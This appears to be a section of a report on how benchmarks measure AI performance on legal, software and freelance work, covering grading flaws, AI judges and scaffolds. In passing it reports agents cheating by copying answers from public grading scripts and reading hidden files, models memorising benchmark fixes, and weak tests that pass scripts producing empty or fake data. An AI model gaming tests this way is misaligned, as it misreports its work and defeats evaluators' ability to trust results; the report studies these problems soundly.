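For Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025), law firms supplied more than 500 questions and documents, along with ideal answers. Another firm found lawyers of average skill, who did the work over two weeks without generative AI and believed it was an ordinary client assignment. An AI judge checked each answer against a list of required elements. The scores below are the average share of required elements each answer contained, so they resemble APEX-Agents' mean score rather than its Pass@1.

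| Task | Lawyers | Best AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey) |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey) |
| Extracting data from documents | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey) |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey) |
| Marking changes to a contract | 79.7% | 65.0% (Harvey) |
| Researching company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

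AI products did best when the answer was in a document they were given. Lawyers did better than the products at revising contracts and at multi-step research, although those results are for products that are now almost two years old. Products with high scores could still miss important material. When asked for all the text about warranty disclaimers in an agreement, every product found at least one of the three relevant clauses, but none found all of them.

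Vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw their results before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from the report entirely, and Harvey withdrew from the task of researching company filings. The published scores may therefore overstate how well legal AI products performed on average.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) tested legal research with 200 questions from law firms. Lawyers and librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The lawyers, who could use any research tool except generative AI, scored 69%. ChatGPT and three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored between 74% and 78%. The specialised products were no more accurate than ChatGPT but cited better sources. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval*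 (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private.

The AI products had a higher average score than the lawyers on 150 questions. Vals AI reports that the products led by an average of 31 points where they won, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they won. Combined, these margins would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, but the actual gap is 5 to 9 points, so Vals AI must have calculated the margins on a different basis.

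Two of the published examples help explain the gap. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission regulates nonprofit organisations, the lawyers gave a brief answer with a single, weak case and scored 18%, while the AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers did better on a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker". They recognised these as securities law terms and scored 100%. Some of the AI products thought the question was about real estate, and the products' scores ranged from 3% to 80%. Part of the AI lead therefore comes from longer answers that match more of the reference answer, and clients may or may not want longer answers.

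Mercor gave 12 junior accountants simplified versions of four tasks from its accounting benchmark (Barton 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes for each. The sample is small, and Mercor chose, simplified and graded the tasks, but the result is a reason not to assume that a professional would score close to 100% on the tests in this section. None of these studies includes a human score for bankers or consultants.

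### The work that the tests leave out

*Introducing APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026), which announced Mercor's benchmark in January, concluded that "No model is ready to replace a professional end-to-end" because models completed less than a quarter of the tasks. A TechCrunch article from the same month, available as BusinessGhana's *Are AI agents ready for the workplace*, suggested that a model able to answer the law questions reliably could replace many lawyers. The best models now answer most of those questions, so the parts of the job that the benchmark does not test matter more than they did in January.

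In Mercor's own survey, the professionals spent 47% of their time on core activities and the rest on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. Tests of finished answers cover only some of the core activities.

The legal tests start with the facts already gathered, but in practice a lawyer has to get them from a client who may not know which ones matter. Lawyers also negotiate with opponents, argue in court and answer for advice that turns out to be wrong. Artificial Lawyer raised a similar objection to the Vals AI research study, noting that dealing with clients and opposing lawyers is also part of the job. The tests also include little drafting. The lawyers in Mercor's survey spent 31% of their core time on contracts, memos and other documents, but only 20 of the 160 original law tasks required a file.

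Consultants spent 43.5% of their time on core activities, and almost a fifth of that went to talking to clients and reviewing colleagues' work. That leaves about 35% of a consultant's time that a test like APEX-Agents could cover. The tasks also come with a defined question and a set of data, whereas a consultant often has to work out what the client's problem is, persuade its staff to hand over the data and convince its managers to act on the answer. Only 5 of the 160 original tasks concerned strategy recommendations.

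In the banking tasks, the instructions usually specify which growth rate, tax rate or share price to use. In a real deal, bankers must choose these assumptions and defend them to a client or a buyer, and a small change can move a valuation by billions of dollars. The tasks include no meetings with investors, no negotiations over price and no coordination between the two sides' lawyers and accountants. Preparing and giving presentations took 11.9% of analysts' core time in the survey, but only 6 of the 480 original tasks across all three professions required the agent to create or edit one.

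Agents in these tests answer the question they are asked, but clients also rely on professionals to raise problems that the clients have not thought of. The tax edition of *DAYJOB*, which the data company Surge AI published in October 2026, tests whether agents do this in 50 simulated client cases. In one, a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An agent correctly told her that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through or took longer than she expected.

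## Tests built from software engineering work

A computer can check a program by running it, while a lawyer's memo needs a reader to judge it. Researchers therefore began testing AI on programming early and have gone through more generations of tests there than in any other occupation. But running a program checks only the cases that somebody wrote a test for, and it can't show whether colleagues would accept the code. Much of the history of these benchmarks has been an attempt to fix those two problems.

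### From a bug report to a graded task

Most open-source projects keep their code on the website GitHub in a repository, a shared folder with a full history of changes. Users report bugs there as "issues". A developer who has written a fix submits it as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, builds each task from a past issue and the pull request that resolved it. In one task, a user of Django, a Python framework for building websites, reported that the login code queried the database even when nobody had entered a username. The fix was two lines that end the login attempt early if the username or password is missing.

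To test a model on this issue, an evaluator restores the repository to its state before the fix and gives the model the code and the text of the issue. The model edits the code. The evaluator then runs two sets of tests, which the model never sees:

- Tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Here, one would attempt a login without a username and check that no query reached the database.
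- Tests that passed before the fix and should still pass, for instance on ordinary logins.

The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The method takes little new work because developers had already written the issues, fixes and tests for their own purposes. It produced 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, but the sample is uneven. Django supplies 850 tasks and SymPy, an algebra library, supplies 386, which together make up more than half of the benchmark (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

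The developers had written their tests to check one particular fix, so some correct alternatives failed them. Some issues were too vague, and some results depended on the operating system or the version of Python. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. Scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard part of announcements of new models.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

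By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

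The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required details missing from the issue. In one task, a user of the code checker Pylint asked for its diagrams to include type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests covered behaviour beyond the issue. One SymPy pull request had fixed three bugs, but the task description covers only one, and models that fixed it correctly failed the tests for the other two.

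The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models were already within a few points of that. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the audit provides little evidence about the opposite flaw, tests so loose that wrong solutions pass.

OpenAI also found that some models solved tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1. It had evidently learned this in training, since Django's code and release notes are public.

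To see how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Given part of one sentence from the Django login issue, GPT-5.2 wrote out the two-line fix. Given only the identification number of another task, Gemini 3 Flash recited its fix. Because GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed them. The results show that each model had seen some of the tasks, but not how many.

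The two flaws make each other worse. If the tests require a name that the issue doesn't mention, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass, while one that works out its own solution will probably fail. A higher score on these tasks can therefore reflect memorization instead of better engineering. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

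### Freelance jobs and harder repositories

OpenAI had already used another source of tasks for its SWE-Lancer benchmark, released in February 2025, which contains more than 1,400 software jobs offered on Upwork for a total of $1 million. A model "earned" the fee for a job if its code passed tests that operate the finished application as a user would. In other tasks, the model acted as a manager and chose between freelancers' proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most at launch, about $400,000. The fees made the score easy to understand, but the jobs all came from one company, Expensify, so they were no more varied than the repositories in SWE-bench.

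When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider set of public and private repositories. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher score. In June 2026 it was well ahead of GPT-5.5, which scored 58.6%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

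OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one inside its repository and a researcher made the final judgement. This process classed 200 tasks as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

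The engineers judged 482 tasks sound. Fable 5's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, so at least 105 of its passes were on tasks the engineers considered broken. For about 69 tasks, the engineers' most common label was tests that cover too little and so let an incomplete fix pass. These tasks can't account for all 105 passes. In the other cases, the model must have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, or the engineers were too strict.

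OpenAI was criticising a test on which a competitor led by more than 20 points. But OpenAI had itself recommended the test, and the finding is hard to dismiss because five reviewers examined each task.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Passing the tests is not enough in a real project, where a maintainer also reads the code. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the non-profit METR, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes.

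The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% would score 50%. These adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

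Sometimes the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. In more serious cases it broke something else or did not fix the bug at all. Most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

The 68% baseline comes from reviews of only 47 fixes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% could therefore have an adjusted score from 43% to 63%.

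The conditions also differed from ordinary review in ways that partly offset each other. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models, but the models had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after criticism. METR expects better instructions to remove many of the remaining faults and does not present the gap as a limit on what AI can do. The changes were also small, with the human fixes averaging about 17 lines.

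### FrontierCode

In June 2026, Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark built around the maintainer's decision. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

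| What the evaluators check | How they check it |
|---|---|
| The change works | They run hidden tests. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the names and structure the agent chose |
| Nothing else breaks | They run the project's own build and style checks |
| The agent's own tests are useful | They run them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The change is no bigger than necessary | They set limits on the files and lines it may touch |
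| The code suits the project | A language model grades it against the maintainer's instructions |

Adapting the tests addresses the Pylint problem because a correct solution no longer fails over a function's name. The maintainer also marks some criteria as blockers, which a solution must meet to be merged. An attempt that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other attempt receives the weighted share of criteria it meets. To find weak criteria, each author tries to get a deliberately bad solution past the grader, then writes an unusual but valid one to check that it passes.

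In one task, the agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning that a C++ program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, but the solution failed a blocker. If someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would end up there.

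Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest 50 FrontierCode tasks and 51.8% on all 150, both the best results at launch. Version 1.1 added a rule that an attempt scores zero if the agent looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, draws on 55% more repositories and requires larger changes, with 89% more lines in the average reference solution. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both.

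| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1, hardest 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 50.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Version 2.0 separates models much better than version 1.1. Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 points on version 1.1 and by about 28 on version 2.0. The Fable models' scores on version 2.0 come from Anthropic's page on Claude Fable 5.2, a model released on 9 November.

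Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% is the minimum share of its attempts that cleared every blocker, because a failed attempt scores zero and a successful one scores at most 100%. The actual share is probably higher. It is also hard to say how far Fable 5.2 is from a good human contributor, since METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted.

Cognition keeps the tasks private, which makes models less likely to see them in training but prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition also competes on its own leaderboard. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) cites a score of 50.0% on version 1.1 to advertise the company's coding model. That model then fell from third to sixth among the eight in Cognition's comparison of the two versions, which is some evidence that the company did not design the new test to favor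 its own product.

Other developers have made tasks longer instead of grading the code more strictly. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks, each of which agents can work on for up to 20 hours. One task is to rewrite the version-control program Git in another programming language. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, which is not a share of tasks completed either, because each task is scored from 0 to 100%.

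### Whether AI saves developers time

How long a developer's work takes with AI depends on the time spent writing instructions, waiting for answers and correcting them, as well as on the quality of the AI's code. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured the net effect on working time in a randomised trial for METR between February and June 2025.

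Sixteen developers listed 246 real issues in projects they had worked on for five years on average. They estimated how long each issue would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. Those who could mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to ignore it. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including any changes after review. The effect is

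S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Developers took 19% longer to complete issues with AI than without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Choosing the issues before the coin flip strengthens the result. Other studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase by producing wordier code or splitting the same work into more pieces. Because the developers could always work without AI, the slowdown suggests they misjudged when it would help.

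The trial does not show that AI slowed programmers in general. These developers knew their code unusually well, their projects averaged more than a million lines and had strict standards, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. The models used in the trial are also long out of date.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut working time by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. AI cut working time by 4% for new recruits, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want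 to do without it. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour.

Leaving tasks out of a trial could greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 13.8, a saving of 31%. If the developer submits only the first seven tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

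METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, but it can't say by how much. Some developers also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they could not easily say how long one task had taken. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, trials that assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI, and fixed tasks that developers can't hold back. Fixed tasks would be less realistic than those in the first trial, which developers had planned to do anyway.

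### Deciding what to build and answering for it

The benchmark tasks begin after someone has decided that the work is worth doing. In SWE-bench, a user reported a fault and the maintainers agreed to fix it. Requests that maintainers refused never became tasks, although deciding what to leave out of a program is an important part of running a project. SWE-Lancer's management tasks come closer to this decision, but the client had already picked the problem and freelancers had drafted the solutions.

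The benchmarks also leave out most of the discussion between maintainers and contributors, who often settle what a change should do in a long exchange of comments. OpenAI gives these exchanges as one reason why the issue, the code and the tests in a benchmark don't always match. An agent in FrontierCode works alone from a short request. The maintainers reward it for guessing well what they meant, whereas a colleague could ask them.

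Grading ends once the code is finished, but engineers who run a service also have to keep it working. When a payment system fails at night, someone has to notice, find the change responsible, decide whether to undo it, and explain the failure to customers. Other consequences take months to appear, as when a design makes each later feature harder to add. Cognition reports from its work with Devin that models still struggle to foresee such consequences and people have to step in. A maintainer can write a grading criterion for a problem they foresee, as with `LOG_WARNING`, but not for one nobody expects.

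AI can already do some of this work. While checking tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, one of Cognition's agents found a security hole in a project's published code. Cognition's staff confirmed it and reported it to the maintainers, who had to decide how quickly to release a fix and whom to warn.

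## Graders and test conditions

A benchmark score can change even if the model stays the same. One grader may accept work that another would reject, and an agent with better software or more time may finish a project it would otherwise leave incomplete. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who graded the work and what software and time the agent had.

### An AI judge for the Remote Labor Index

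Grading by people is slow. For Scale AI's Remote Labor Index (RLI), it takes about 132 hours of evaluators' time per model. The RLI paper lists the time and expense among the benchmark's limitations because they make it hard to test new agents often.

An AI judge would remove most of this cost, so the Center for AI Safety built one and reported the results in July 2026. The judge was an agent that inspected the AI's work and the professional's in real applications, then decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers calibrated it on work by four older systems (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max). People had passed 3.3% of that work, and the researchers set a single threshold so that the judge passed about the same share. They then gave it work by two newer models.

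| Work graded | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. But its scores are not comparable with human scores. The judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, and people gave Claude Fable 5 a rate of 15.8%, so anyone comparing the two figures would conclude that GPT-5.5 was the better model.

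For the older systems, the calibration made the judge pass the same number of projects as people did, but it may not have passed the same projects. On GPT-5.5's work, the judge passed 43 projects and people passed only 15, so at least 28 of the judge's passes were wrong. That is at least 12% of the 225 projects that people had failed, compared with at most about 3% for the older systems. The judge's rate of wrong passes was therefore at least about four times as high when the work came from better models.

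One likely reason is that failed work by newer models looks more like good work. For a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. The 3D model that should have produced the picture was a malformed shape with no surface detail. A client who opened the 3D file would see the problem at once, but a judge that relied on the picture would not. The Center for AI Safety argues that checking such work takes skill with professional software, one of the main weaknesses of current agents. The judge therefore has much the same limitations as the agents it grades.

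Giving a judge access to the files helps. *AJ-Bench* (2026) found across 155 tasks that judges able to act in the test environment consistently did better than judges that only read the output. But the Center's judge could already open the files and still passed far too much work.

A simple agreement rate would have made this judge look better than it was. It agreed with people on at most 88% of GPT-5.5's projects (212 of 240), while a judge that failed every project would have agreed with them on 94%.

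### Agreement with experts

OpenAI's AI judge for GDPval seems to come close to human experts. It agrees with them 65.7% of the time, compared with the experts' 70.8% agreement with one another, so its margin over chance is about three quarters of theirs.

However, Patwardhan and colleagues found that the judge, which runs on GPT-5, agreed less with experts about the work of strong OpenAI models. They point to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Experts also disagree more with one another about strong models' work, because weak work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. That can't explain the whole pattern, because the judge's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with one another when it graded models from other companies.

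The 65.7% figure also excludes 12 of the 220 published tasks that the judge could not grade reliably. The judge had no internet access, could run only Python code, and struggled with sounds other than speech. Missing fonts made some documents look different from what a client would see. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading.

An AI judge can match human graders on average and still be a poor substitute for them. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, the AI judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the average from reviewers who graded blind, though the reviewers' highest and lowest scores for the same answer differed by 23.9 points on average. A stricter statistical test compared the judge with an expert who had helped create the material. GPT-5.4-mini passed this test on answers written by people but failed it on answers written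 by AI. On whether the legal result was correct, the correlation between the judge and people fell from 0.76 for human answers to 0.62 for AI answers. A developer who validated a judge only on students' exam papers would miss this problem.

The judge in *APEX-Agents* almost always agreed with experts, but its task was easier because each criterion was a short factual statement, such as a figure that the answer must contain, and the judge did not have to operate any software. Even so, *APEX-Agents* advises caution about differences of less than one percentage point between models. Tasks that end in a few checkable facts are cheap to grade reliably, which gives benchmark makers a reason to prefer them.

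### What the grader checks

Even a perfectly accurate judge checks only the criteria it receives, and a single criterion can decide most of the score. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants on 100 everyday tasks. In one, the assistant had to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group could reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that supported its choice. The assistants chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts (98%), but met all nine criteria in only 220 (26%). Another 518 attempts failed only because the assistants did not name the required files. Without that criterion, the pass rate would have been 87%.

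The criterion was fair because the request asked for the sources and a person might want to check them. But the 26% does not measure how often AI picks the right restaurant.

Hua and colleagues examine the opposite problem, tests that check too little. They propose that every benchmark publish a one-page record with four fields, so that readers can compare what a task requires with what the grader checks. The table shows this record for a task from APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark. The agent has to write a Python script that uploads a list of users to a cloud storage service.

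| Field | What it records | The user-list task |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work the task stands for | Carrying out a procedure and keeping records |
| Tested setting | The materials, tools, role and starting point | A file called `users.csv`, login details and a simulated storage service; the task ends before the script goes into real use |
| Required work product | What the next person or system needs | A working script and a stored file whose rows match `users.csv` |
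| Evaluated result | What the grader checks | The script runs and leaves a correctly formatted file, with something in it, in the right place |

The last two rows of the table differ. The six tests check that a file exists and has the right format, but none of them compares its rows with the original list. Hua and colleagues ran the official solution and three altered versions of it. The first altered version uploaded five made-up users, the second uploaded only the first row of the list, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. When they added a check that compared the uploaded rows with `users.csv`, the official solution still passed and the altered versions failed.

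They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type, in which agents connect cloud and business services. In 12 tasks, the tests checked all the content that should come from the source data. In ten they checked part of it, and in three they checked none. An agent could therefore pass 13 of the 25 tasks with altered data. In the most extreme case, a script that was supposed to archive customer support tickets never contacted the ticket system. It uploaded a table with headings and no tickets, reported that it had archived zero tickets, and passed all 14 tests.

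Eleven of the 13 tasks with gaps produce a collection of records, while 10 of the 12 well-tested tasks produce a single record or value. A person is also less likely to notice an error in a long table than in a single value.

Hua and colleagues confirmed the gap by running altered scripts for only two of the 13 tasks, and judged the others from the test code. Two researchers coded the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of 25. A third agreed with the final result on all 25, but only after the team had clarified its definitions using the same tasks. The audit shows that wrong work could pass, but not how often a model's wrong work did, so we can't use it to work out how much lower the published scores should be.

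Hua and colleagues divide the requirements that a benchmark leaves unchecked into evaluation gaps and scope boundaries. An evaluation gap is an unchecked requirement that appears in the task's instructions or the benchmark's own claims, and the makers should add a check or claim less. A scope boundary is a requirement that comes only from how a real workplace operates, and it is not a flaw in the benchmark. For example, one GDPval task is to build a form for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants. The instructions say that the form must work for every type of applicant, but the public rubric does not check this, so a score from that rubric has an evaluation gap. A real grants office would also need someone to sign off the assessments and archive them, but the task does not ask for this, so it is a scope boundary.

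### The tools an agent gets

Brand and Burnham suspected that the 79 tools in the APEX-Agents scaffold were holding models back. Many only wrapped standard Python packages, which models probably know better than the new commands, and the models also had to manage which tools to load. Brand and Burnham expected a coding scaffold such as Claude Code to do better.

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested a version of this idea on all 480 original tasks. They ran the same models on these tasks with either 20 special-purpose tools or only a shell, a program that runs typed commands and code. Tokens in the table below are the word fragments a model reads and writes.

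| Model | Tools | Pass rate | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Special-purpose tools | 24.2% | 397,000 | $0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Shell only | 30.0% | 215,000 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | Special-purpose tools | 23.3% | 328,000 | $0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | Shell only | 28.3% | 176,000 | $0.40 |

The shell raised each model's pass rate by 5 to 6 points and cut its cost. With the same tools, the two models were less than 2 points apart. The result supports Brand and Burnham's suspicion, although the researchers used a smaller set of tools than the one Brand and Burnham had criticised. Scores in corporate law changed least, perhaps because legal tasks depend more on reasoning about documents than on handling them.

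On TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with 174 tasks, both models passed about 50% of tasks with the shell and about 25% with special-purpose tools. The researchers had to design the special-purpose tools themselves for this benchmark, so part of the gap may come from the quality of those tools.

A shell also gives agents more ways to cheat. While developing the experiment, Mak and colleagues found agents copying answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts and reading the files behind simulated coworkers instead of asking them questions. The researchers blocked access to the scripts and encrypted the files before the runs they reported. Without those steps, the more capable set-up would have scored higher partly because its agents cheated.

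The higher score is the better estimate of what the models can do, but an employer that limits agents to approved tools, as a bank might, should expect results closer to the lower score.

### Time, money and a second agent

The Remote Labor Index allowed up to $30 of computing per project at launch. For the July 2026 results, along with the 24-hour limit and the added professional software, it raised the budget to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, with an added tool that let the agent look at a screen, click and type. The agents also had a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one.

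The Center for AI Safety also added a critic, a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would. It opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief. The first agent then revises its work until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. The Center reports that agents tend to overrate their own output, and that the critic improved results and made extra spending more useful. The Center did not publish scores for the same models without the critic, so the size of the effect is unknown.

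A critic can be useful even though an AI judge was unreliable on the same projects. The first agent can work on each real fault the critic finds, even if the critic misses others, whereas a judge that misses one serious fault wrongly passes the project.

A larger budget also affects what an automation rate means. The median project cost its client $200, so many projects cost less than the $150 that Fable 5 could spend. An agent that spends $150 on a project that a freelancer sold for $100 raises the automation rate, but a client would save nothing by using it. Mazeika and colleagues therefore defined a second measure, "autoflation", the fall in the total cost of all the projects if each one goes to the cheapest worker who can complete it:

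Autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lower of human and AI cost for each project) / (sum of human costs)

If the AI fails a project, its cost counts as infinite, so the human price applies. Suppose an AI completes two projects for $150 each, and the human prices are $100 and $400. The automation rate is 100%, but autoflation is 1 − (100 + 150) / 500, or 50%.

Some improvements need only a better prompt. GPT-5 often lost GDPval comparisons because of bad formatting, so Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. It then did so in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by 5 points, more than the roughly 4-point gap between GPT-5 and the older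 o3 in the main results.

### Comparing models in different scaffolds

Benchmark tables often list a model's name and score without the scaffold (also called a harness). *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Papers often present much smaller improvements, of 2 to 4 points, as meaningful advances in models.

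Koc and colleagues provide the largest comparison, with 84,600 attempts by 19 models in five scaffolds during November and early December 2026. Their tasks are everyday errands, so the scores are of little use for judging any occupation, but they show how much results depend on the scaffold. The table gives the pass rates of the five best models in two of the scaffolds, and the gap between each model's best and worst results across all five scaffolds.

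| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Gap between best and worst scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4% | 64.7% | 9.9 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0% | 60.0% | 5.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 63.6% | 11.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 56.6% | 56.8% | 4.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.1% | 63.7% | 9.6 points |

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by almost 8 points in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold but trails it by almost 5 in OpenAI's Codex. Across the 18 models that ran in all five scaffolds, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scaffold. The typical gap between the best and worst model in a scaffold was 47.9 points, compared with 8.3 points between a model's best and worst scaffold. Among the five best models, the typical gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between scaffolds, so the scaffold mattered at least as much as the model.

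Several of the researchers help to maintain OpenClaw, one of the other scaffolds, but it came third of the five on average, so the results do not suggest that they favoured it. Each pass rate in the table is based on 900 attempts, so two of them could differ by up to about 4.5 points by chance alone. Chance could explain some of the smaller gaps, but not the gap of almost 10 points between GPT-6 Astra's best and worst scaffolds.

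No scaffold is best for every model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) finds that a scaffold that raises one model's score can lower another's, and warns that some differences come from how well researchers connected a scaffold to the test. It cites a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), nine models' scores varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points across scaffolds, but a Qwen model's varied by 39.2.

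There is some evidence that better models need less help from their scaffolds, but it is mixed. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared a very simple scaffold with OpenHands, which has more features, on SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands added 13.6 points to the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 points to that of its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. In the results from Koc and colleagues, however, the scaffold mattered slightly more for the five best models than for the whole group. A lead of a few points between top models in different scaffolds is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

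## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

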